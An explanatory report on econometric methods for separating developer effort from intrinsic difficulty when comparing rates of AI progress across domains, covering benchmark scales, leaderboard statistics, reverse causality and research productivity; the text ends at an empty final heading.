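# Methods for separating developer effort from intrinsic difficulty in domain rates of AI progress

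## Why a rate of progress does not reveal its cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) highlights recent gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, but notes that leading systems still have trouble counting the objects in an image. Household robots lag further, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 12% on real household tasks. Developers may have worked harder on the fast domains, or the same amount of work may produce more progress there. Anyone who wants to forecast the slow domains needs to know which. A laboratory that moved money and staff to household robots could expect quick improvement if the gap is due to effort, but little improvement if progress in that domain takes more work.

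A domain here is a loosely bounded group of tasks that call on similar skills and that researchers test together, such as competition mathematics or driving. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 8 models on 54 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found large differences within software engineering alone. Scores on short programming problems were close to the maximum, while making existing programs run faster remained hard. Calculating a single rate of progress for coding therefore requires choosing which tasks to average.

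The rate of progress is the proportional growth, per month or per year, in some measure of what the best systems can do. It is usually reported as a doubling time. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the research organisation METR, reports doubling times from about 3 months for a mock mathematics contest to about 20 months for Tesla's driving software. In that comparison, time horizons for operating ordinary computer programs were far shorter than those for mathematics but doubled at a similar pace, so a low level of capability does not imply a slow rate of progress.

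Developer effort means the money, staff, data, compute (computing power) and attention that developers direct at one domain. Intrinsic difficulty means how little the domain improves per unit of that effort, given the methods of the time, so it can change when methods do. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traced the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024 and found a jump in 2020, when its programmers introduced neural networks. The game had stayed the same, but a given amount of programming work now improved the engine more.

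### Where effort enters a model

Developers make a modern AI model in stages. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns patterns across all of this material at once.

The result is a base model, which has a broad stock of information but which nobody has yet trained for any particular use.

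Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and further training on material from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images.

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a scoring procedure rewards a model's desirable outputs and penalises the rest, so that the model produces the rewarded kind more often. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a check that the answer is correct.

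Pretraining serves every domain together, so there is no obvious way to assign part of its cost to law and part to chemistry, although a developer can tilt the mixture of data. Post-training is easier to direct at a particular domain, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. How much each laboratory favours particular domains is mostly unknown, because developers disclose little about their data and training. Researchers therefore use an effort proxy, which is an observable quantity, such as papers or spending, that stands in for the effort they cannot see.

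### Three measures of difficulty

"Difficult" has at least three working measures, and they can rank the same two domains in opposite orders.

The return per unit of effort is closest to the definition above. If two domains receive the same money, people and compute for a year, and one improves half as much as the other, that one is more difficult. But this measure requires a figure for effort, which is missing.

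A second measure is the scaling exponent. As developers train larger models on more data, the error on a task often falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the training compute and α is the exponent. Suppose α is 0.3 in one domain and 0.1 in another. Ten times the compute halves the error in the first domain but reduces it by only about a fifth in the second, where halving it would take roughly a thousand times the compute. A small exponent therefore indicates a difficult domain, and researchers can estimate it without knowing any developer's budget. But the exponent describes only the response to general compute. A domain with a small exponent might still improve quickly once someone assembled the right post-training data.

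Human completion time is the easiest of the three to collect. A task that takes a skilled person eight hours counts as harder than one that takes ten minutes. But human time can badly understate or overstate how hard a task is for machines. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds. People succeeded around 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The essay also notes that AI systems quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. If human time determined difficulty for machines, a given model would have roughly the same time horizon in every domain, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

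Human time also differs in kind from the return per unit of effort, because it measures the length of a task rather than the speed of progress in a domain. AI can progress quickly in a domain even when its tasks take people a very long time.

### The model r = θ·E^λ

A small formula makes the problem exact:

r = θ·E^λ

Here r is a domain's rate of progress and E is the effort it receives. The factor θ is the domain's ease, so a low θ means high intrinsic difficulty in the first of the three senses. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate; if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by about 41%; if λ is 0, effort makes no difference. A reason to expect λ to be below 1 is that research is hard to divide among many people at once. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

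Take two imaginary domains. Ability in domain A doubles every 4 months and in domain B every 20, so A's rate is five times B's. Suppose that A also receives 25 times the effort. Dividing one equation by the other gives

r_A / r_B = (θ_A / θ_B) × (E_A / E_B)^λ, or 5 = (θ_A / θ_B) × 25^λ.

A single equation cannot determine both λ and the relative ease of the two domains, so different values of λ explain the same gap differently. If λ = 0.5, the effort term is 25^0.5 = 5, which accounts for the whole gap and implies that the two domains are equally easy. If λ = 0.25, the effort term is about 2.2, and a difference in ease accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2.

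| Return to effort, λ | Factor due to effort | Factor due to ease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.2 |

In the bottom row, A is five times harder than B and improves faster only because developers put so much more effort into it. The effort ratio is also uncertain. If A received 10 times B's effort instead of 25, then even with λ = 0.5, A would be about 1.6 times easier than B.

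Nobody observes λ directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says good estimates of the returns to research effort in frontier AI are hard to obtain, and uses ordinary software research as the closest proxy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a value for λ when calculating its other parameters for software research, and its documentation uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another. Both values appear in the table, and whether ease accounts for a minor part of the gap between A and B or most of it depends on which one is used.

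The formula is a cut-down version of one that growth economists have used since the 1990s, the Jones law of motion, which Erdil and colleagues write as

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.

In this equation, A is the level of the technology, I is the research input, and the left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as A rises. When β is zero, the growth rate depends only on θ and I, as in the simple formula. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the fuller form to AI research as a whole, with research labour as the input.

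Leaving out β can be misleading. Suppose that the input grows by a steady percentage every year and that β is above zero. The technology can then grow at a steady rate only if A^(−β)·I^λ stays constant, which requires the growth rate of A to equal λ/β times the growth rate of I. This rate does not depend on θ. Over a long enough period, ease helps to set a domain's level of technology, while the domain's growth rate depends on λ/β and on how fast its effort is growing. Domain A might progress faster than domain B because its budget is rising faster, even if the budget is no larger.

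This steady state also explains why economists have better figures for the ratio than for λ alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates returns to research from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Effort here combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that help with research. But splitting A's lead over B at a given moment requires λ itself and a measure of effort in each domain. The paper also calls for laboratories to publish their spending on experimental compute across domains and over time. Even a long series of inputs may be too weak to estimate λ. Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research input should at least fit the record better than the assumption λ = 0, and report that in practice often no measure does so significantly.

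θ includes everything that effort does not explain, so it combines several causes. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) found that AI models were cheaper than older methods 9.3 percentage points more often than expected in Earth and space sciences, and 5.9 points less often than expected in the life sciences. It attributes such differences to the structure of the prediction tasks, the maturity of the competing methods, or the "intrinsic learnability" of the data. Only some of these factors are properties of the subject matter, since mature methods result from earlier researchers' effort.

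### Scores on different scales

The example so far has assumed that the rates of A and B can be divided by each other, but real benchmarks seldom allow this. Margondai and colleagues cite one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, which asks a system to repair real software. A point on one benchmark has no fixed relation to a point on the other, so the larger gain on SWE-bench does not show that software is the faster domain. Ten points may represent a batch of nearly identical problems or most of the difference in skill between a student and an expert. Margondai and colleagues give a similar warning about their own chart, where each row allows comparison only within one benchmark.

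The choice of scale can make steady progress look like a slowdown. AlgoTune is a benchmark in which systems write faster versions of existing algorithms. To compare its results with others, Shi and colleagues convert a speed-up of x into the score log(x) / (log(x) + 1), for any x above 1. With natural logarithms, the first doubling of speed raises the score from 0 to about 0.41, the second adds 0.17, and the third adds 0.09. This conversion is a sensible way to keep scores between 0 and 1, but it makes three equal improvements look as if researchers were running out of ideas.

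Doubling times also depend on the choice of measure. Replacing a measure x with its fifth power makes every doubling time five times shorter, although no system has changed. The whole gap between A and B could arise in this way, and in the formula it would appear as a higher θ for A, so A would wrongly seem easier. Erdil and colleagues raise the same difficulty for measures of efficiency in general, since it may be unclear whether the right quantity is X, its logarithm or its exponential. Much of the time horizon's appeal is that it uses a common unit, minutes of human work. Some differences in method remain, however, because METR had to handle the Tesla data in an entirely different way from the rest, and Tesla shows the slowest progress in METR's range.

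### Four things that blur the comparison

Even with better scales and a reliable λ, four complications would remain, each of which can lead researchers to mistake developer effort for low intrinsic difficulty, or the reverse.

Reverse causality here means that developers put effort into a domain because it is already improving or looks easy. Shi and colleagues describe a loop in domains with busy public leaderboards, where frequent measurement encourages developers to optimise, scores rise, and the rise attracts more attention. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this loop as peculiar to AI, where the measures of progress are also the targets developers train towards, and contrasts AI with medicine, where practical and ethical limits rule out such a loop.

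Domains A and B show how this can bias an estimate of λ. If an analyst plots the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of effort, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, because A has 5 times B's rate and 25 times its effort, and log 5 is half of log 25. That slope attributes the whole difference in rate to effort. But the same plot would also result if the true λ were 0.25 and A were a little over twice as easy as B, and had received more money for that reason. Adding more domains would not remove the bias if easier domains consistently attracted more effort.

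Spillover is improvement in one domain caused by work on another. It makes the slower domain's true input larger than its budget. Suppose a tenth of the effort on each domain also benefits the other. B, which has 1 unit of its own, then has an effective input of 3.5 units, and A has 25.1. The effective ratio falls from 25 to about 7. With λ = 0.5, effort accounted for the whole fivefold gap before spillover was included, but now it accounts for a factor of 2.7 and leaves a factor of 1.9 for ease.

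The fraction that spills over is unknown, but it may well be large, since pretraining is shared work and Shi and colleagues found that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in scores across models. Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to combine the research behind them into a single series.

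Data supply is the amount of relevant text or other data that exists whether or not a developer seeks it. Bengio and colleagues report that performance tends to decline when people use languages other than English, which are scarcer in the training data. The internet happened to contain more English, so this decline does not show that the other languages are intrinsically harder to learn or that developers put more effort into English. An analyst who measures effort only by money and staff will include a rich data supply in the formula's θ, where it counts as ease. If a developer pays people to write or record missing data, those data count as effort instead.

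Data supply can also lead to reverse causality. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), a study of companies, argues that how well AI works depends on the quality, accessibility and structure of the data in a domain, and hypothesizes that firms in domains more ready for AI increase their investment in it. If so, good data raise both θ and E. Checkable answers are similarly hard to classify, because one can treat them as a property of mathematics and code or as the result of investment in graders, the programs that mark a model's work.

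Benchmark selection, the choice of which tests people build and keep, determines which rates of progress are visible. METR considers it plausible that researchers build benchmarks for domains where progress is likely in the months after publication, which would bias the record towards fast domains. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. If a domain lacks such tasks, there will be no curve to show whether it is progressing.

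Progress also becomes harder to measure as scores approach the maximum. The best models already score above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues studied, so those tests can register little further progress. For their own new collection, they started from 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most 33% of trials. Choosing tasks that current models usually fail is a good way to make a test that lasts, but it gives a poor sample for separating developer effort from intrinsic difficulty. Models may fail at a task because it is hard or because no developer has worked on it yet.

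Some of the failures came from broken tasks rather than from intrinsic difficulty or a lack of developer effort. Human reviewers examined the hardest candidate tasks and rejected roughly one third as broken. On one audio benchmark, the testing software discarded the sound before passing the task to the model, then graded the model as though it had received the audio. Low scores on such tasks look like evidence of difficulty until someone inspects the tasks.

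## Papers and leaderboard entries as predictors of progress

The effort term E in r = θ·E^λ is missing, and the easiest substitute is a count of the public activity that effort produces. Researchers who work on a benchmark publish papers, cite earlier ones, use its dataset and submit scores to its leaderboard, a public ranking of the systems tested on it. Anyone can collect these counts for thousands of benchmarks and check whether the ones with the most attention improve fastest. If they do, the result is still hard to interpret, because progress also attracts attention and many attempts can raise a record by luck alone.

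### The regression and its coefficients

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log r = log θ + λ·log E. An analyst who has a count P in place of the effort E can fit

log r_i = a + b·log P_i + c·X_i + e_i

to a set of benchmarks. The subscript i labels the benchmark, and X_i is some other known feature, such as the size of its training data. The intercept a sets the overall level. The slope b is the estimate of λ, so if b is 0.5, a benchmark with four times as many papers improves twice as fast. The coefficient c gives the effect of the other feature among benchmarks with equal attention. The residual e_i is whatever remains, and the analyst would read it as the benchmark's ease relative to the rest. With natural logarithms, a residual of 0.7 belongs to a benchmark that improved about twice as fast as its attention and features predict.

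The slope b equals λ only if papers rise in proportion to effort, which is doubtful. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat papers as an output of research. Their equation is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations and A is productivity. They set α at 0.20, based on the share of income that American research organisations spend on wages, and apply the equation to the whole field over several decades. If it also held across domains, a domain with ten times the compute and the same staff would publish only 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as many papers. A regression on papers would then give a slope five times the true return to compute, because a small difference in papers would reflect a large difference in compute.

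Measurements of the rate r_i can also be unreliable. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets from Papers With Code, a public repository that links papers to benchmark scores. Its annotators had used 812 names for performance measures, including 63 variants of the F1 score. The team reduced the list to 187 measures but could not match 271 of the names, such as "Test", to any measure. Random errors of this kind make the estimate of b less certain but do not bias it. A poor choice of measure can do more harm. If 95% of the cases in a test belong to one class, a program that always names that class has an accuracy of 95%, so accuracy has almost no room to show progress.

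Some ways of putting benchmarks on a common scale make them unsuitable for this regression. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) divides each gain on a benchmark by the total gain between its first and last record. This helps show when the gains came, but it makes the gains on every benchmark add up to 1, which removes the differences in total progress that the regression should explain. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of benchmark progress gives more weight to measures with more contributions and rises when new benchmarks appear, so regressing such an index on the number of entries would put attention on both sides of the equation.

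### What happened on popular and neglected benchmarks

The study closest to this regression is *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019), which covers tests of language understanding. Storks, Gao and Chai plotted the number of public leaderboard submissions against the gap between human accuracy and the best machine accuracy. Among benchmarks with few submissions, the gap varied widely and had no visible relation to the number of submissions. On the few benchmarks with many submissions, machines had surpassed human accuracy, most clearly on two versions of SQuAD, a test in which the system answers a question by marking part of a passage. Using linear regressions, they found no statistically significant link between accuracy and the amount of training data, or between the gap and the year of release.

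These results are compatible with a return to effort, but the pattern depends on a handful of very popular benchmarks and concerns the level machines had reached by October 2019, not how fast they reached it. It also depends on the human score, because a low score is easier to overtake however much work goes into a benchmark. People scored only 77.0% on the first version of SQuAD, perhaps largely because the marking penalised them for leaving out unnecessary words. On RACE, another reading test, crowd workers scored 73.5% and experts 94.5%, so the choice of people can change the gap between machines and humans by 21 points.

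Researchers abandoned the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story. It had plenty of data and had existed for several years, yet machines remained well behind people. The winning entry in an early contest had shown that systems could score highly by picking up habits of writing style. By October 2019 nobody had submitted to the leaderboard for over a year, and Storks and colleagues suggest that researchers had lost interest. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task was. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of low effort, because a flaw in the test had driven the researchers away.

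Ott and colleagues met the same ambiguity on a larger scale, across 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language according to their full text, though one abstract gives 1,688. They list three reasons why a curve of record scores may go flat: technical ability has stopped improving, researchers have turned to other things, or scores have reached the maximum. Only the first points to intrinsic difficulty, but the curve can look the same in all three cases.

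Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves into three groups by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early, and in 241 it hardly moved for a long time and then jumped. A late jump is as ambiguous as a flat line, because a new method may have made the task easier or researchers may have only then started to work on it.

The selection of these curves also creates a problem for the regression, because it mostly excluded benchmarks that received little attention, and an analyst needs those to learn what happens without attention. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from at least three different dates. The sorting required at least five entries over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the total.

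Attention is also very uneven among the benchmarks that remain. Ott and colleagues found that, across all years in Papers With Code, the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that researchers on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets from 2015 to 2020. A few famous datasets therefore largely determine the slope b, as SQuAD did for the pattern in the 2019 survey.

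Koch and colleagues also found that researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks. This makes dataset use a weaker proxy for effort in a particular domain, because some papers using a dataset address a different task. Citations have a similar weakness, because a paper may cite a benchmark only as background. Citations also keep accumulating after a success, so they are especially likely to follow progress.

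Leaderboard entries represent different amounts of work. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked around 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the researchers and institutions behind them. Communities that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the record. A paper count that treats a student project and a long collaboration as equal will therefore measure effort badly. Giving more weight to groups that set records would not fix this, because the measure of effort would then include the progress it is supposed to explain. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

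When these studies appeared, teams commonly trained or adapted a system for one benchmark, so a leaderboard entry was a sign of work aimed at that benchmark. In the tests that Shi and colleagues ran, by contrast, each general model's score would count as an entry even though nobody had built the model for the benchmark.

Shi and colleagues also collected the best scores that others had reported over time. They found the most sustained competition in mathematics and software engineering, where scores were updated frequently and new systems quickly replaced the leader. Tests of long documents and tool use had fewer results and often slower progress. The researchers suggest that these domains may look slower partly because people repeatedly test fewer systems on them and because consistent testing is harder. In the regression, infrequent testing would lower both P_i and the measured r_i, which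 would produce a positive slope even if the extra attention to other domains had not improved performance there.

### How more attempts raise a record

A record is the best of all attempts so far, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if no method ever improves. For example, if the scores of entries to a benchmark always followed a normal distribution with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the record would still tend to rise as more entries were submitted.

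| Number of entries | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above average | Expected record | Expected share of entries that set a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 73.1% | 29% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 76.5% | 0.7% |

A benchmark that goes from 10 entries to 100 in a year would gain 1.9 points, while one that goes from 10 to 20 would gain only 0.7. The first would seem to progress about three times as fast, and a regression of progress on the number of entries would have a clear positive slope.

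Whether this rise is an illusion depends on why the scores vary. If the entries differ in real quality, more entries yield a better top system. That is a return to effort, though it comes from a wider search and not from better methods. If the scores differ only because some entries were lucky with the particular questions in the test, nothing has improved. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variance. The best of 1,000 entries, 6.5 points above the average on the leaderboard, would then be only about 3.2 points above it on fresh questions.

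Researchers have tried to measure how much chance affects real leaderboards. *MS MARCO* (2021), which analyses a benchmark for search engines, re-ranked the systems on new random samples of the test questions. The leading system stayed first in 72.7% of the samples, and the second-ranked system came first in 24.2%. *SALUS* (2026) examines errors in BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn ordinary questions into database queries, and estimates that 37% of the queries in the public part are flawed. Under a worst-case assumption about these errors, the leader would need to be about 5.1 points ahead of a rival for 95% confidence that it is better, and it is not that far ahead of any of the next 20 systems. The ranking on a hidden test set agrees fairly well with the public one, with a rank correlation of 0.66, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. However, the hidden set may contain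 similar errors, so the agreement does not show how much of the ranking reflects real quality.

Competitors can also use the published scores to tune their next entry to the test. *The Ladder* (2015) reports that when a competitor does this deliberately, the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions could produce ten times the error. However, the paper reports little such overfitting in submissions from a real contest. Analysts therefore have to estimate the correction for overfitting from evidence about each benchmark, not from the number of entries.

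A record of every attempt makes it easier to separate luck from improvement. *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much AI agents, systems that act over many steps, improve at a task during two hours of repeated submissions. On a fixed set of 18 tasks, this gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. The newer GPT models also submitted more often, which could explain part of the growth. But other model families did not submit more, and a larger share of later models' submissions beat their previous best. If the quality of attempts stays the same, this share falls as attempts accumulate, as the last column of the table shows. The larger share is therefore good evidence that later models learned more from each attempt.

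### Attention that follows progress

Even a perfect measure of progress and effort would leave the problem of reverse causality. Suppose that developers favour easy domains, but not perfectly:

log E = log θ + ν

Here ν is random variation in effort that is unrelated to ease and has variance s², the same as log θ. The true λ is 0.5, so log r = log θ + 0.5·log E.

Ordinary regression estimates the slope as the covariance of log r and log E divided by the variance of log E. Ease and noise each contribute s² to the variance of log E, which is therefore 2s². The covariance of log θ and log E is s². The estimated slope is

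b = λ + s² / 2s² = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

This estimate is twice the true value. The analyst would expect a domain to progress twice as fast if its effort doubled, but the rate would rise by only about 41%. The analyst could not detect the error from the fit, because effort would appear to explain 80% of the variation in the logarithm of the rate. If λ were zero, so that effort had no effect, the same regression would still return 0.5.

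The bias can also run the other way. If developers concentrate on the domains that are giving them trouble, so that log E = −log θ + ν, the regression returns a slope of 0 even though the true λ is still 0.5. This probably happens to some extent as benchmarks approach their maximum scores and researchers leave for harder ones. But there is also evidence that attention follows success. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that a new record becomes a "watershed" for many members of a research community. The sign of the bias may therefore change as a benchmark ages.

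Errors in the effort proxy also distort the estimate. Suppose that the logarithm of the paper count equals log E plus an unrelated error with variance 2s², the same as the variance of log E. The error doubles the denominator in the regression but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the slope falls from 1.0 to 0.5. This is the correct value, but only because two errors cancel, so a plausible value of b does not show that the method has worked.

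### Lags, fixed effects and attempts below the record

A common remedy is to explain this year's progress by last year's papers, an approach called lagged attention. A breakthrough in 2026 cannot have caused papers in 2025, so this design excludes the rush of work that follows a new record. It does not help if developers could already see that the domain was easy. If ease lasts from year to year and last year's effort followed it as described above, regressing the new rate on the old effort still returns 1.0.

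Adding next year's attention to the regression is a useful check. Work that hasn't been done yet cannot improve this year's scores, so if next year's papers predict those scores, attention is probably following progress, or something else is driving both. Publication delays make even this test less reliable, because a paper published in January may describe work from the previous summer.

Fixed effects deal with lasting ease more directly. They give each domain its own intercept a_i and each year its own intercept g_t:

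log r_it = a_i + g_t + λ·log E_it + e_it

The estimate of λ now depends on how a domain's rate changes when its own effort changes. Suppose domain C starts with 1 unit of effort and improves by 10% a year, while domain D has 16 units and improves by 80%. D has 16 times the effort and 8 times the rate, so comparing the two on log scales gives a slope of 0.75. The next year, C's effort quadruples to 4 units and its rate doubles to 20%, while nothing changes in D. This means that λ is 0.5. The analyst can then calculate each domain's ease by dividing its rate by the square root of its effort, which gives 10 for C and 20 for D. D is therefore twice as easy, and its greater effort explains the remaining factor of four in its original lead.

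The method is meant to achieve this separation, but it relies on ease staying constant. A new method, such as Stockfish's neural networks, can make a domain easier and attract more programmers at the same time. If yearly changes in effort follow yearly changes in ease with equal noise, the fixed-effects regression returns 1.0, just as the simple regression did. This matters most for the 241 curves that were flat and then jumped, where an analyst would need to know whether the new method or the new researchers came first.

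Progress on a benchmark also tends to slow as the benchmark ages. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) analysed 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, converting error rates to log-odds so that gains near 0% and 100% were easier to compare. They modelled the size of the t-th improvement as proportional to t^β and estimated an average β of −0.573, which would make the tenth improvement about 27% as large as the first. Speedrunning records, for finishing a video game in the shortest time, had an average exponent of −1.297, which implies a tenth improvement about 5% as large as the first. If attention to a benchmark grows while its gains shrink, a fixed-effects regression may show a negative association between attention and progress. To avoid this, the analyst has to compare benchmarks at a similar stage.

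Short records make it difficult to estimate a separate intercept for each benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla's main fit had an average of only 3.8 improvements per benchmark. They estimate that the first improvement on a benchmark typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, while individual improvements differ from their own benchmark's curve by a factor of about 2.9. With so few observations, a separate intercept for each benchmark would be mostly noise.

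They handled this with random effects, which treat each benchmark's intercept as a draw from a common distribution, so each estimate also uses data from the other benchmarks. This worked well for forecasting records. It would not work for estimating λ, because a random-effects regression on attention assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to attention, and developers may prefer easy benchmarks.

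Counting the attempts below the record is the most practical remedy, because it addresses how more attempts can raise the record by luck alone. With all the scores, an analyst can subtract the gain expected from luck or track the median entry instead of the best. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that results below the record capture an important and useful part of the activity on a benchmark. However, a famous leaderboard attracts beginners as well as experts, and many weak entries can pull the median down while the leading systems improve.

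Records of failed attempts would also help distinguish a hard problem from a neglected one. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives an example from mathematics involving the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 touching spheres for roughly 40 years before a burst of improvements. The record could have stood that long because hundreds of people tried and failed to beat it, or because few tried. Future data may be no clearer, because the leaderboard described in the paper stores an AI agent's submission only if it beats that agent's previous best, so unsuccessful attempts aren't recorded.

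### Closed laboratories and newer proxies

Publications are least informative about effort at companies that keep their methods private. For example, two domains might each receive 100 units of effort, with universities publishing one paper per unit and closed laboratories publishing one per 20 units. If universities do 80% of the work in the first domain and 20% in the second, the first produces 81 papers and the second 24. The first domain then appears to have received more than three times as much effort. If both progress at the same rate, a regression that uses paper counts to measure effort will make the second domain look easier.

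Papers also seem to have become a poor guide to recent inputs. In Douglas and Verstyuk's historical data, papers doubled about every ten years, while their index of benchmark progress doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk think they underestimated the growth of computing power in AI research after 2010. Assuming faster growth would improve the fit for the benchmark index but not for papers.

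Hugging Face says in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the revived repository now accepts blog posts and code repositories as well as formal papers. It gives the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 as an example of a release missing from the main preprint server. The change should make the record of results more complete, but it will not show how much work went into each result, since a laboratory can announce a year of training in a single post.

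Leaderboards can supply more detail if someone collects it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) studies SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which systems fix faults in real software. Each entry on its public leaderboard consists of a name, a date, a score and a link. To learn who made the systems and how, the researchers searched the web and read the descriptive files submitted with each entry. They still dropped a planned comparison of countries because the country was unclear for many entries. Such data could help separate companies from universities, or systems built for software repair from general models.

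Extra work on a single benchmark can noticeably raise scores. Shi and colleagues found that outside teams had beaten the study's best results on several tests by using specialised models, specialised software around the model or larger compute budgets. To include that work in P, an analyst would need to know its cost, which leaderboard entries do not normally give.

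## Spending, compute and outside shocks to effort

Economists who study the speed of progress usually measure research spending instead of counting papers. They can get a company's research budget from its accounts, or its computing power from technical records, without guessing how much work each publication took. But success also attracts funding, so better measurement does not remove reverse causality. Economists therefore look for changes in effort caused by something outside the field, such as a war or an ageing population.

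### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as growth divided by research input:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / S

Here A is the level of a technology and S is the effective number of researchers, calculated as spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If those workers earn $100,000 a year, a budget of $10 million counts as 100 researchers. Dividing by earnings stops rising pay from looking like rising effort. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as firms pay them less.

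Many models of economic growth contain an idea production function, an equation relating research input to progress. In its simplest form, the growth rate of a technology A equals α·S, where S is the number of researchers and α is their productivity. If α is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep the technology growing at a fixed rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this on several technologies, the best known being Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. They treat it as steady growth of 35% a year. Using the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, they found that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth was steady, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart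 disease.

The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, they found a fall by a factor of 8. A broader measure gave 26. Intel's spending alone gave 347, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Every version shows a large decline, which was enough for their purpose. Comparisons between domains are more sensitive to this choice, because measuring one domain by its leading company and another by its whole industry could easily put them in the wrong order.

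Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by effort, also equals ease only when λ is 1. In the formula r = θ·E^λ, where θ is ease, research productivity is θ·E^(λ−1). Domain A, with five times B's rate and 25 times its effort, has one fifth of B's research productivity, yet the two are equally easy if λ is 0.5. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their main case and repeat the analysis with λ = 0.75. With λ = 0.75, an 18-fold rise in effort with no change in growth means ease fell by a factor of about 9.

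Past effort may have caused part of the decline in research productivity, since an industry that rapidly expands its research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it fell so sharply in semiconductors. Low research productivity in a popular AI domain could similarly mean that developers have already made the easier improvements.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an American economic research organisation, objects to describing ideas as "harder" to find. After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each would add well over a million times as many transistors as before. Ideas look harder to find only if one expects constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues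 partly concede this, and write that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Anyone who compares domains also has to choose between percentage and absolute measures, because a domain's returns can fall in percentage terms while rising in absolute terms.

### What the data can identify

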